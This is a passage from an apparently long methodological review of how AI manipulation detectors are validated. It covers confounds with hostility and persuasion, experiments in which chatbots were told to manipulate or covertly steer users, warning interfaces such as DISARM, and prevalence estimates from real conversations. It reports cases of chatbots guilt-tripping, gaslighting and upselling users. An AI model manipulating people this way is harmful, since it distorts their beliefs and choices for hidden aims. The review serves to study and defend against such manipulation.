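| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 40% |
| RoBERTa trained on hate speech | 86% | 74% |
| RoBERTa trained on MentalManip | 90% | 53% |
| Llama-2-13B trained on MentalManip | 84% | 38% |

Every dialogue in the dataset had already matched a key phrase or been picked out by GPT-4 and BERT, so even the non-manipulative ones looked unusually suspicious. These rates therefore don't imply that GPT-5 Chat would flag 80% of ordinary conversations.

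The two RoBERTa rows are easy to compare because both detectors flagged similar shares of the manipulative dialogues. The detector trained on hate speech flagged manipulative dialogues 12 percentage points more often than non-manipulative ones, so recognising hostility helps a little on this dataset. Training on MentalManip widened that gap to 37 points, so the labels also reflect something the detector didn't learn from hate speech.

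It is less clear how many of the false alarms hostility caused. Neither team reports separate rates for hostile and calm dialogues, and false alarms could also occur because a model's definition of manipulation is broader than the annotators'. Gao and colleagues give an example in which a small model misclassified emotional talk. Two people were arranging a visit, and the model's output described one of them as inducing guilt because she had mentioned a past event and then asked for something.

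One proposed improvement is intent-aware prompting, in which the model first summarises the speakers' intentions. It slightly increased GPT-4's false alarms when Ma and colleagues tried it, and Gao and colleagues had mixed results with three smaller models. With Phi-3.5-Mini, false alarms fell from 83% to 48% and the share of manipulative dialogues caught fell from 94% to 73%, which means the model got better at separating manipulative from non-manipulative dialogues. With Qwen2.5-3B, false alarms fell from 36% to 12%, but the share caught fell from 62% to 28%, so the main change was that the model flagged fewer dialogues of both kinds. MiniCPM3-4B flagged nearly everything with or without the method. Intent-aware prompting therefore doesn't reliably reduce false alarms, and when it does, the model can miss many more manipulative dialogues.

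### Chatbots told only to persuade

Persuasion is harder to separate from manipulation than hostility is, because a persuader and a manipulator both want someone to choose a particular option. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write conversations between a chatbot and a user. They instructed the models to use one of seven manipulative tactics in some conversations, only to persuade in others, and to be helpful in the rest. Seven annotators then judged the conversations.

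They saw manipulation in about 84% of the conversations with a manipulative tactic, 75% of the persuade-only ones and 10% of the helpful ones. They saw gaslighting in 56% of the persuade-only conversations, fear enhancement in 27% and guilt-tripping in 26%.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites this work as finding that manipulation often emerges "even under seemingly benign prompts". Some of the conversations support that reading. In one, a navigation app's assistant offers a driver a faster route for a fee. When he asks for a free alternative, it says the free routes will leave him stuck in traffic, and it keeps pushing until he subscribes. Customers would complain about a human salesperson who did this. But whether the assistant misled him depends on how good the free routes are, which can't be determined because the app is fictional.

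Other features of the study suggest the annotators counted ordinary persuasion as manipulation. They had learned that gaslighting means causing someone to doubt their own judgement and rely more on the manipulator's advice. A doctor who correctly tells a patient that his chest pain isn't indigestion does both. More than a third of the annotations were for conversations about controversial propositions, where any good argument against the user's view could fit the definition. The annotators also agreed poorly on individual tactics, with an alpha of 0.38 for gaslighting and 0.23 for guilt-tripping, compared with 0.61 for manipulation in general.

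The 75% probably includes both real manipulation and false alarms, so it isn't a reliable estimate of either the false-alarm rate or how often persuasive chatbots manipulate.

Contro and colleagues don't report how often the classifiers flagged the persuade-only conversations, but their other figures give a rough lower limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96% of the conversations that the annotators considered manipulative. Even if every one it missed was in the persuade-only group, it flagged at least about 60% of that group.

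The figures also suggest that a program could do well on this dataset without detecting manipulation. A program that flagged a conversation whenever the chatbot pushed an option would flag all the manipulative-tactic and persuade-only conversations and none of the helpful ones. Based on the number of annotations in each group, its precision would be about 82% and its recall 97%, compared with 87% and 96% for Gemini and 79% and 83% for the best small model. Gemini may well recognise more than pushing, since its precision was higher, but its overall result is weak evidence of that.

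A fourth group of conversations would help to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. The prompt would tell the chatbot to persuade the user with only true and relevant reasons, and someone would check its claims against a fact sheet for each scenario. If annotators or detectors still flagged most of these conversations, they would be reacting to persuasion.

### Changing one property at a time

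Minimal pairs are pairs of texts that differ in a single property. To test a detector for both hostility and manipulation, a researcher could write four versions of the same request:

- **Calm, no guilt trip:** "Can you lend me £200? It's fine if you can't."
- **Hostile, no guilt trip:** "Can you lend me £200? It's fine if you can't, but answer your bloody phone."
- **Calm guilt trip:** "Can you lend me £200? I never asked for anything when I looked after Mum."
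- **Hostile guilt trip:** "Can you lend me £200? I never asked for anything when I looked after Mum, so answer your bloody phone."

Suppose the researcher writes 100 such sets about different subjects, and a detector returns these average scores:

| | Calm | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guilt trip | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Guilt trip | 0.30 | 0.82 |

The guilt trip raises the detector's score by 0.18 in calm messages and 0.27 in hostile ones. Hostility has about twice the effect, raising the score by 0.43 without a guilt trip and 0.52 with one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector would typically flag a hostile message with no guilt trip and pass a calm message that has one.

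Writing hundreds of sets by hand is slow, so researchers can have a language model rewrite existing texts instead, which is called counterfactual rewriting. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) took passages that Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated above 0.8 and had DeepSeek rewrite them to score below 0.1. A researcher could make manipulative messages polite in the same way and check whether a detector still flagged them.

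But the rewriting may remove the manipulation along with the insults, so people who haven't seen the detector's scores would need to check each pair. Some manipulation can't be separated from hostility. If a man shouts at his wife until she agrees to something, his anger is the tactic, and a calm version would be a different act. A better control is equally angry shouting that demands nothing from her.

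Existing datasets offer partial versions of this test. Each of the 401 entries in *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) pairs a harmful and a safe reply to the same prompt. This holds the topic constant, but the replies can still differ in tone, length and helpfulness. For *IMPACTeen*, Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) generated texts about teenagers from 330 combinations of topic, relationship, setting, influence technique and other features. The same technique appears in different settings, so a detector can't rely on one setting to recognise it. They also generated versions of 40 texts without any influence, which is the right kind of comparison, but 40 is few in a dataset of 1,021. The techniques also include humour and flattery, so the dataset covers social influence more than manipulation.

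Researchers often skip tests like these. GESIS, a German social-science institute, publishes a checklist for text classifiers that includes counterfactual tests, comparisons of errors across known subgroups of the data, and a check that the classifier can distinguish its construct from similar ones. The documentation for the checklist's worked example, a sexism detector, covers the first two but not the third.

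### A multitrait-multimethod matrix

Minimal pairs show how a detector responds to artificial changes. To see how its scores behave on ordinary texts, researchers can use a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced the matrix for psychological tests.

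In this invented example, an LLM judge and a group of human coders both rate 300 messages for manipulation and for hostility. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, and the others are correlations.

| | Judge: manipulation | Judge: hostility | Humans: manipulation | Humans: hostility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: manipulation | (0.97) | | | |
| Judge: hostility | 0.70 | (0.98) | | |
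| Humans: manipulation | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.70) | |
| Humans: hostility | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

The judge's manipulation score has a correlation of 0.45 with the humans' manipulation ratings (same trait, different methods) but 0.70 with the judge's own hostility score (different traits, same method). The judge clearly fails the criterion that the first kind of correlation should be higher than the second. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which used the matrix to test ergonomic assessments, lists this among the usual criteria.

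The correlation between the judge's manipulation scores and people's manipulation ratings should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by different methods. It barely does, at 0.45 against 0.42 and 0.35. The 0.42 is the correlation between the judge's manipulation scores and people's hostility ratings, so the scores predict how hostile people find a message almost as well as they predict how manipulative people find it.

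Random errors in the human ratings could explain part of the failure, because they lower correlations. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This raises the 0.45 to 0.55 and the 0.70 to 0.72, so the judge would still fail.

The judge's manipulation score reflects something that its hostility score doesn't, though a general reaction to unpleasant messages may influence both. If the manipulation score were just the hostility score plus random noise, we would expect it to have a correlation of 0.70 × 0.35, or about 0.25, with the humans' manipulation ratings. The actual correlation is 0.45.

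The judge's hostility score alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in the humans' manipulation ratings, and adding its manipulation score raises this to about 20%. The manipulation score therefore adds some information, but anyone who used it as a pure measure of manipulation would largely be measuring hostility. It would be a good idea for researchers to run the same comparison with a sentiment score or an off-the-shelf toxicity score before paying for a more expensive detector.

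A partial correlation answers a related question: how well would the judge and the humans agree about manipulation if all the messages were equally hostile? Controlling for the humans' hostility ratings gives:

(0.45 − 0.42 × 0.40) / √((1 − 0.42²) × (1 − 0.40²)) = 0.34

About three-quarters of the original correlation remains after controlling for hostility. This figure could be too high, because errors in the hostility ratings mean that some of hostility's influence remains. It could also be too low, because controlling for hostility discounts cases in which someone used anger to manipulate.

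The human ratings can have the same fault as the judge's, since a coder who finds a message nasty may rate it higher on both scales. Using different coders for each trait would reduce this problem. For the machine scores, separate prompts would help, and a different kind of measure would help more. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of personality-like traits in language models, uses human ratings as its main criterion because LLM judges may share biases with the models they rate. It also counts simple features, such as response length and exclamation marks, which don't depend on any rater.

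### How much correlation with hostility is acceptable

Manipulation and hostility often occur together. Someone who controls a partner through guilt may well insult her too, and intimidation is both hostile and manipulative. A valid manipulation score should therefore correlate somewhat with hostility, and a score with no correlation would probably be failing to detect intimidation.

This is why rules from other fields don't always transfer. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. That may be sensible for personality traits that are supposed to be largely separate. In the invented example, the same-trait correlation is 0.45, so the judge would pass only if its scores were almost unrelated to hostility across methods. No one should expect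 that of manipulation.

In *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) propose stating such expectations as numerical limits. They set a minimum for a measure's correlation with things it should be related to, and a maximum for its correlation with things it should be distinct from. They recommend basing these limits on earlier evidence, benchmarks, expert opinion or knowledge of the subject. Hostility should be both related to manipulation and distinct from it, so its correlation with a manipulation measure needs both a minimum and a maximum.

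In the example, the researchers could set these limits from the human ratings before looking at the judge's scores. The coders' ratings of manipulation and hostility correlate at 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.30 to 0.49 for 300 messages. Correcting for the coders' unreliability gives a range of about 0.39 to 0.64. The judge's corrected correlation of 0.72 is above that range, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain it. Dell and Rambachan suggest reporting how far a measure is inside or outside each limit, here 0.08 above the upper limit, so that readers can see whether a slightly different limit would change the conclusion.

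The researchers should write the range down in advance. Otherwise, they could easily try 50 prompts and report the one whose correlation looked right, or widen the range until the detector they preferred passed. Dell and Rambachan warn that AI makes it easy to search through measures in this way. Using a new set of messages for the final test would give some protection.

The range also depends on the definition of manipulation and the kind of text. Manipulation defined as pressure should overlap more with hostility than manipulation defined as hidden influence. A range based on arguments between couples won't suit customer-service chatbots, which are almost never rude. When hostility hardly varies, even a badly confounded detector will show little correlation with it.

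For companion chatbots, warmth may be a more important confound than hostility. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps replied when users said goodbye. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, and the most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. A detector that relies on hostility would probably miss many of these replies, while one that relies on affection might flag a harmless goodbye such as "I enjoyed talking to you. Sleep well!" Testing a detector for this confound would require pairs of equally affectionate goodbyes in which only one tries to stop the user from leaving.

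## Whether scores predict changes in belief and behaviour

Even if a detector always separated manipulative goodbyes from affectionate ones, its owner wouldn't know whether the manipulative ones keep users in the app. Finding out requires measuring what people believe or do afterwards. Not every theory of manipulation requires this evidence, since a failed attempt can still be manipulative. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that it would be useful in practice, because if cues reliably predicted changed beliefs, a developer could estimate a model's influence before release just by counting the cues.

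### Nine experiments with a one-sided chatbot

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a policy. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they rated their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other.

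The team then randomly assigned people to three groups. Two groups talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. For the first group, the team instructed the chatbot to use manipulative cues. For the second, the team gave it only the covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison shows what a chatbot adds beyond one-sided reading.

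Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two choices that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to an invented campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra bonus on the investments they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

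The team counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way moved at least half the remaining distance to the chatbot's end of the scale. Someone who started on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 96 to 98 counts as strengthening but a move from 52 to 75 doesn't, and a move from 49 to 51 counts as a switch.

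Most of the results are reported as odds ratios. In the policy experiments, 371 of the 660 people who talked to the chatbot instructed to use cues strengthened their belief, which gives odds of 371 to 289, or 1.28. Among the people who read cards, 312 of 666 did so, which gives odds of 0.88. Dividing 1.28 by 0.88 gives an odds ratio of about 1.46. With the covert-goal chatbot, 377 of 684 people strengthened their belief, for an odds ratio of 1.39 relative to the card readers.

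An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is, so the table converts the published counts to percentages.

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
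| Switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Both chatbots clearly influenced people in the policy and finance experiments. Their effect on behaviour was smaller than their effect on stated beliefs, and the difference in donations in the policy experiment could be due to chance.

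### Three times the cues, much the same effect

The cue rates given earlier come from the policy experiments, where the chatbot instructed to use cues did so in 30.3% of responses and the other did so in 8.8%. Yet the two chatbots did about equally well on all four policy outcomes, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

This is the study's best evidence that counting cues predicts influence poorly. The team assigned people at random, so the two groups should have been equally persuadable at the start. Errors in labelling individual replies also matter less in a comparison like this.

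The cues may still have had an effect. The share of people who strengthened their belief differed by 1.1 percentage points between the two chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to 6. The groups also didn't differ completely in the cues they saw, because many people in the first group may have seen few and some in the second group saw several.

If each of five replies independently had a 30.3% chance of containing a cue, roughly 84% of people would see at least one, compared with about 37% if the chance were 8.8%. The instructions would then have exposed an extra 47% of people to a cue. If the cues caused the whole difference between the groups, seeing one would raise the chance of strengthening a belief by 1.1 / 0.47, or about 2 percentage points, with an interval from −9 to 14. This experiment therefore can't rule out an effect of 10 points, which would matter a great deal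 to a campaign.

The chatbot instructed to use cues did significantly better than the other on three outcomes, all outside policy. It strengthened more beliefs in finance and health, and switched more people in health. But the team counted cues only in the policy conversations, because it had validated its judge only on those, so there are no cue counts for finance or health, where the instructions seem to have made a difference.

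Something other than the cues may also explain the health results. Participants rated the chatbot's knowledge at 3.32 out of 5 when it had instructions to use cues and 2.78 when it didn't. They rated its helpfulness at 3.16 with the instructions and 2.71 without them. On policy topics, the two versions got nearly the same ratings. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training made it stiff and repetitive on health topics. The longer instructions might have given it more to talk about.

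The health cards also worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews. The covert-goal chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73). This does not show that the chatbot was harmless, because the same conversations might have looked quite persuasive compared with duller cards.

### Which cues went with changed beliefs

The team also checked whether people who encountered a particular cue were more likely to change their beliefs or behaviour. People were less likely to shift in the direction the chatbot was pushing when it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings, for instance by questioning the news media. These are corrected results, which the team published after finding a data-filtering error in an earlier version.

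Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is no clean mapping between how often a model uses cues and how much it influences people. That is a fair summary, but the correlations can't support the stronger claims that cues don't predict effects or that guilt trips backfire.

One reason is the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes give up to 32 correlations, although the team left out cues with too few observations. Even if no cue were related to any outcome, 32 tests at the usual threshold would produce one or two significant results on average. The team did not correct for this and describes the analysis as exploratory. Results that pass the strictest threshold, 0.001, are much less likely to be flukes.

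Another is measurement error. The standard correction for unreliable ratings also works in reverse, with multiplication in place of division, to show how far error would weaken a true correlation. Suppose the true correlation between a cue and belief change is 0.40, the cue labels have a reliability of 0.7, and the measure of belief change has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be:

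0.40 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24

Changes in opinion are harder to measure than opinions, so a reliability of 0.5 is plausible even for a simple slider. If each rating has a reliability of 0.85 and the ratings before and after correlate at 0.70, the reliability of the change is only (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.50. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels out most of what people believed, because it stayed the same, but the errors in both ratings remain. Recording the change only as yes or no loses more information. A cut at the middle of a bell-shaped distribution would reduce the 0.24 to about 0.19.

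Random error can't explain why fear and guilt had *negative* correlations, however. It shrinks a correlation but doesn't reverse its sign.

### When resistance causes the cues

The negative correlations more likely arose because the chatbot resorted to fear and guilt when people weren't being persuaded. Such appeals would be unnecessary with someone who was already close to agreeing.

In this invented example, a fear appeal makes everyone 10 percentage points more likely to change their mind. The chatbot uses it on 20% of the people who are easy to persuade and 80% of those who are hard to persuade.

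| | Changed their mind after a fear appeal | Changed their mind without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to persuade | 28 of 40 (70%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Hard to persuade | 48 of 160 (30%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 76 of 200 (38%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

The fear appeal helps persuade both kinds of people, but in the bottom row it seems to have the opposite effect. A researcher who saw only that row would tell developers not to worry about fear appeals.

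There is a little evidence that this happens. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with cues more than doubled, to 64.5% when the chatbot had explicit instructions and 22.3% when it did not. Half of the simulated personas had instructions to challenge the chatbot's advice, which may have provoked more cues. But the published rates combine all the personas, and the team could prompt the chatbot more aggressively because no real person was at risk.

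Country could distort the correlations in a similar way. In the policy experiments, Indian participants were more likely than others to sign or donate, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. If the chatbot also used different cues in India, a difference between countries could look like an effect of the cues in a simple correlation. Belief and behaviour may also not be interchangeable, so a score that predicted one of them in India might not predict the other.

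Researchers could reduce the problem by counting cues only in the chatbot's first reply, before the person has had much chance to resist. Randomly assigning the chatbot a tactic to try in each conversation would be better still, because researchers could then compare people by the assigned tactic, regardless of what the chatbot went on to do.

### Facts as a rival explanation

Both chatbots in the policy experiments argued for one side, and good arguments can change minds without manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their outcome persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. Both chatbots did better than the cards, and neither did much better than the other, as we would expect if people mostly responded to the arguments.

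Other experiments support this explanation. Akbulut and colleagues cite large studies by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in which the richness of a chatbot's factual claims mattered more for persuasion than personalisation or model size. They also cite experiments in the US, Canada and Poland in which AI persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The number of factual claims in a conversation might therefore predict belief change much better than the number of manipulative cues.

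A detector's predictive record is hard to interpret unless researchers measure both manipulation scores and the number of factual claims. Suppose manipulation scores correlate at 0.20 with belief change, the number of factual claims correlates at 0.45 with it, and the two measures correlate at 0.45 with each other because a chatbot that tries harder to persuade uses more manipulation and more facts. After controlling for factual claims, the correlation between manipulation scores and belief change is about zero, so the detector seemed useful only because its scores rose with the number of factual claims.

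The opposite can also happen, because a reply with three sentences on guilt has less room for evidence. If cues and facts correlate at −0.30 and cues have no overall correlation with belief change, controlling for facts gives the cues a positive correlation of about 0.16. In that case, telling a chatbot to use cues would replace one source of influence with another, and the total influence might hardly change. Nobody has published a count of factual claims for the DeepMind conversations, so it isn't clear whether this happened there.

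Facts in this sense needn't be true or fairly chosen. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that prompting and further training can make a model more persuasive but sometimes less accurate. So some of the persuasion that a fact count predicts could well be manipulation, including the cherry-picking that the eight cues leave out.

### Detection prompts and everyday advice

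*The Hidden Puppet Master* tested several detectors against belief change more directly. The researchers recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK to ask GPT-4o for advice on subjects such as money, work, health and relationships. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden incentive and a set of manipulative tactics. Two of these conditions used a harmful incentive, such as making the user dependent on the chatbot or promoting a product, and the other two used a prosocial one. In three of the six conditions, the chatbot also had a profile of the user.

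Participants rated a statement related to the chatbot's incentive on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of 5 to 10 exchanges. For someone who asked, "Should I start investing?", the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, in either direction. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

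GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from earlier work. Scores from the *CLAIM* and MentalManip prompts for detecting manipulation had correlations of 0.039 and −0.022 with the size of the belief change. The correlation was 0.007 for a deception prompt and ranged from −0.049 to 0.018 for ratings of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness. None differs significantly from zero. With more than a thousand conversations, the margin of error is about 0.06 either way, so the study would have detected even a fairly weak relationship.

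The one exception was a prompt for rating how persuasive the chatbot was overall. Its scores had a correlation of 0.137, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Because the prompt measures persuasion, this result doesn't support the case for manipulation detectors.

A lack of manipulation in the conversations does not easily explain the failure, because two people's ratings of a small sample separated the four manipulative conditions from the other two almost perfectly. The failure is a serious problem for anyone who planned to use these prompts to measure influence.

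The researchers may have missed a relationship, though, because they used the absolute size of the change as the outcome. A person who moved 20 points towards the chatbot's goal counted the same as one who moved 20 points away. If everyone in the flagged conversations moved 15 points towards the goal and everyone in the unflagged ones moved 15 points away, the flag would predict the direction perfectly but have no correlation with the size. A better outcome would be movement towards the chatbot's goal, with the sign reversed where a prosocial chatbot argued against the statement.

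The test also evaluates prompts more than detectors, because GPT-4o applied every prompt, including a courtroom prompt and one designed for film dialogue, to conversations it had helped write. A model trained on advice conversations might do better. A yes-or-no prompt that flags nearly everything, as many do on MentalManip, is unlikely to correlate strongly with any outcome because its answers barely vary.

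### Can a language model predict the change?

The researchers also had four language models predict each person's final rating from the conversation, the statement and the starting rating. The predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.46 for GPT-4o, 0.44 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.41 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.38 for DeepSeek V3.1. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

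These correlations are far better than those of the detection prompts, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* presents them as moderate but genuine predictive ability. But the models were at best a little more accurate than a program that always predicts no change, and two of the four were slightly less accurate. People's ratings moved by about 15.7 points on average, so that program's average error would also be 15.7 points. The average error was 14.3 points for GPT-4o, 15.6 for DeepSeek, 15.9 for Gemini and 16.6 for Llama.

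The correlations have a different problem. The predicted and actual changes are both calculated by subtracting the same starting rating from a final rating. People who start at 95 have little room to go up, and some of them chose 95 carelessly and will pick a lower number next time. A program could therefore predict some of the change from the starting rating, without reading the conversation.

A model could simply predict a final rating of 50 for everybody. If ratings were equally spread out before and after the conversation, the correlation between its predicted changes and the real ones would equal the standard deviation of the changes divided by twice the standard deviation of the ratings. The changes had a standard deviation of 22.4, so the correlation would be 0.45 (22.4 / 50) if the ratings had a standard deviation of 25, and 0.37 if they had one of 30. Those two values span nearly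 the whole range of correlations the four models achieved.

A formula that moved each rating part of the way towards the average would avoid the large errors produced by always predicting 50. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25, the formula's typical error (root mean square) would be about 20 points, the same as GPT-4o's. That standard deviation is an assumption, so this doesn't prove that the models learned nothing from the conversations. But their results need to be compared with a formula like this before anyone concludes that they did.

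Even a model that beat the formula might have done so by using the users' messages, which the transcripts include. If a user writes "Thanks, I'll sign up tonight", a model could predict the result from that reaction without measuring how manipulative the chatbot was. Researchers could check for this by giving the models only the chatbot's replies, or only the first few exchanges.

### Do warnings protect people?

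A score that can't predict who will be influenced might still be useful for warning people. Two experiments have tested this with live conversations.

Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted the manipulative chatbot from *The Hidden Puppet Master* and gave it a harmful hidden incentive in every conversation. Of their 488 participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and 238 used DISARM, an interface that interrupts after the chatbot's third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tags each reply that contains a tactic. Users can click on a reply to see the relevant phrase, the name of the tactic and the incentive it may serve.

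People moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.30 points with it. The difference of 12 points (confidence interval about 8 to 16) is large for a study of this kind. People who saw the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions much less, rating them 3.51 out of 7 compared with 5.02. People's confidence in their own beliefs rose by about the same amount in both groups.

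Smith and colleagues describe this as 78% less belief shift. The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable than the percentage, because participants discussed topics on which they had given low ratings, and low ratings tend to drift upwards when people answer again. If drift accounted for 3 points of the movement in each group, the chatbot would have moved people by 12.3 points without DISARM and 0.3 points with it. That would be a 98% reduction, but the difference between the groups would still be 12 points.

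Timing may have inflated the effect. DISARM showed participants a full report on the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives when the conversation ended, and they re-rated the statement straight afterwards. Some may have given the answer they thought a sensible person would give after reading it. A second rating a week later would help show whether their beliefs had really stayed the same.

The experiment also didn't use a classifier. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM displayed the plan. DISARM therefore had access to the manipulator's intention, which a transcript seldom contains. The researchers had tried an LLM classifier on the text alone, but its agreement with two of the authors was close to chance (kappas from 0.010 to 0.106). The two authors agreed with each other only moderately (0.352 to 0.486). The 12 points therefore estimate what disclosure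 might achieve if a nearly perfect detector existed.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues did use a real classifier. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and then prepared a work presentation with GPT-4o, which was told to use one of five DarkBench patterns at ten fixed points. For example, the chatbot praised one hotel warmly and gave another a single flat sentence, though the first was more expensive and had worse reviews. Participants could accept or reject its recommendation each time.

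One group got no help. Two groups read a briefing about dark patterns beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The last two groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked whenever an open-weight model (Llama 3.3 70B) detected a dark pattern. One could dismiss the warning, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

| Group (30 people each) | Accepted the chatbot's steered recommendations |
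| --- | --- |
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Live warning, reply required | 63.0% |

Only the group with dismissable warnings differed significantly from the group without help. With dismissable warnings, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% without help. The researchers had wrongly predicted that requiring a reply would work best. The warnings didn't make people report more manipulation. Participants could flag any message that seemed suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

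No group did the tasks with an honest chatbot, so the 71.7% doesn't measure how much the dark patterns influenced people. Many participants may have accepted a suggestion that followed a compliment because the suggestion was good.

### Would any warning have worked?

Neither experiment separates the effect of accurate detection from the effect of any warning. People will probably trust a chatbot less if a banner says it may be manipulating them, whether or not anything has detected manipulation. DISARM's users all talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether the interface would also make people distrust honest advice.

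In the dog experiment, nearly a third of the warnings in the group with dismissable warnings appear to have been false alarms, judged against the script. Per person, the classifier caught about 8.7 of the ten scripted patterns and raised about 4.1 alarms on turns with no scripted pattern. The script is a reasonable guide, since human coders found dark patterns in only 2% of a sample of the supposedly clean turns. People still resisted the chatbot's steering, which could be because the correct warnings helped them or because frequent warnings made everyone warier.

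The briefings involved no detection, so they offer a partial comparison with the live warnings. People accepted an average of about 60% of the steered recommendations across the two briefing groups and about 58% across the two groups with live warnings. These results don't show an advantage for live detection, but the groups are small, so there could still be one.

The data for a better test may already exist. Participants also made choices on turns where the chatbot wasn't trying to steer them, and the classifier ran in every group, including those that never saw its warnings. An analysis could therefore take the turns it wrongly flagged and compare people who saw the warning with people who didn't. If those who saw it rejected far more of the honest suggestions, the warnings would be making people suspicious in general.

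A new experiment could settle the question more directly by comparing real warnings with sham ones. Each person in the sham group would get as many warnings as someone in the real group, but at randomly chosen turns. Half of each group would talk to a manipulative chatbot and half to an honest one. If detection matters, real warnings should reduce the manipulative chatbot's influence more than sham ones do, and people should still accept good advice from the honest chatbot. If the two kinds of warning work equally well, a fixed notice on the screen would do the same job as the classifier for much less money.

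## Estimating how often manipulation occurs in real conversations

Before adopting warnings of any kind, a platform would want to know how often its chatbot manipulates people. Experiments like DISARM can't measure this, because the researchers decide how manipulative the chatbot will be. The obvious method, running a detector over real conversations and reporting the share it flags, can give a rate many times the true one when manipulation is rare, even if the detector is right about nearly every conversation.

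*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used this method on about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. The study measured the potential for disempowerment, which is a wider idea than manipulation. On its definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A man who has Claude write every text to his new girlfriend, and sends them unchanged, can count as potentially disempowered even though Claude did only what he asked. The definition could also miss some manipulation, such as an accurate insurance recommendation made to earn a hidden commission. The study's rates are therefore not rates of manipulation, but estimating those would raise the same statistical problems.

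### How the study arrived at its rates

The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, screened all 1,499,397 conversations and passed on 110,233 (7.35%). It discarded purely technical work, simple factual questions and conversations with malicious users.
2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three were for the potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions. The other four were for "amplifying factors", such as the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the chatbot.
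3. Where the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, which the researchers call actualised disempowerment. A user might say, for example, that she had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it.
4. Opus summarised what happened in each conversation, an algorithm grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. This let the researchers study patterns without reading people's conversations.

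| Measure | Share of conversations | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe potential for reality distortion | 0.076% | 1,140 |
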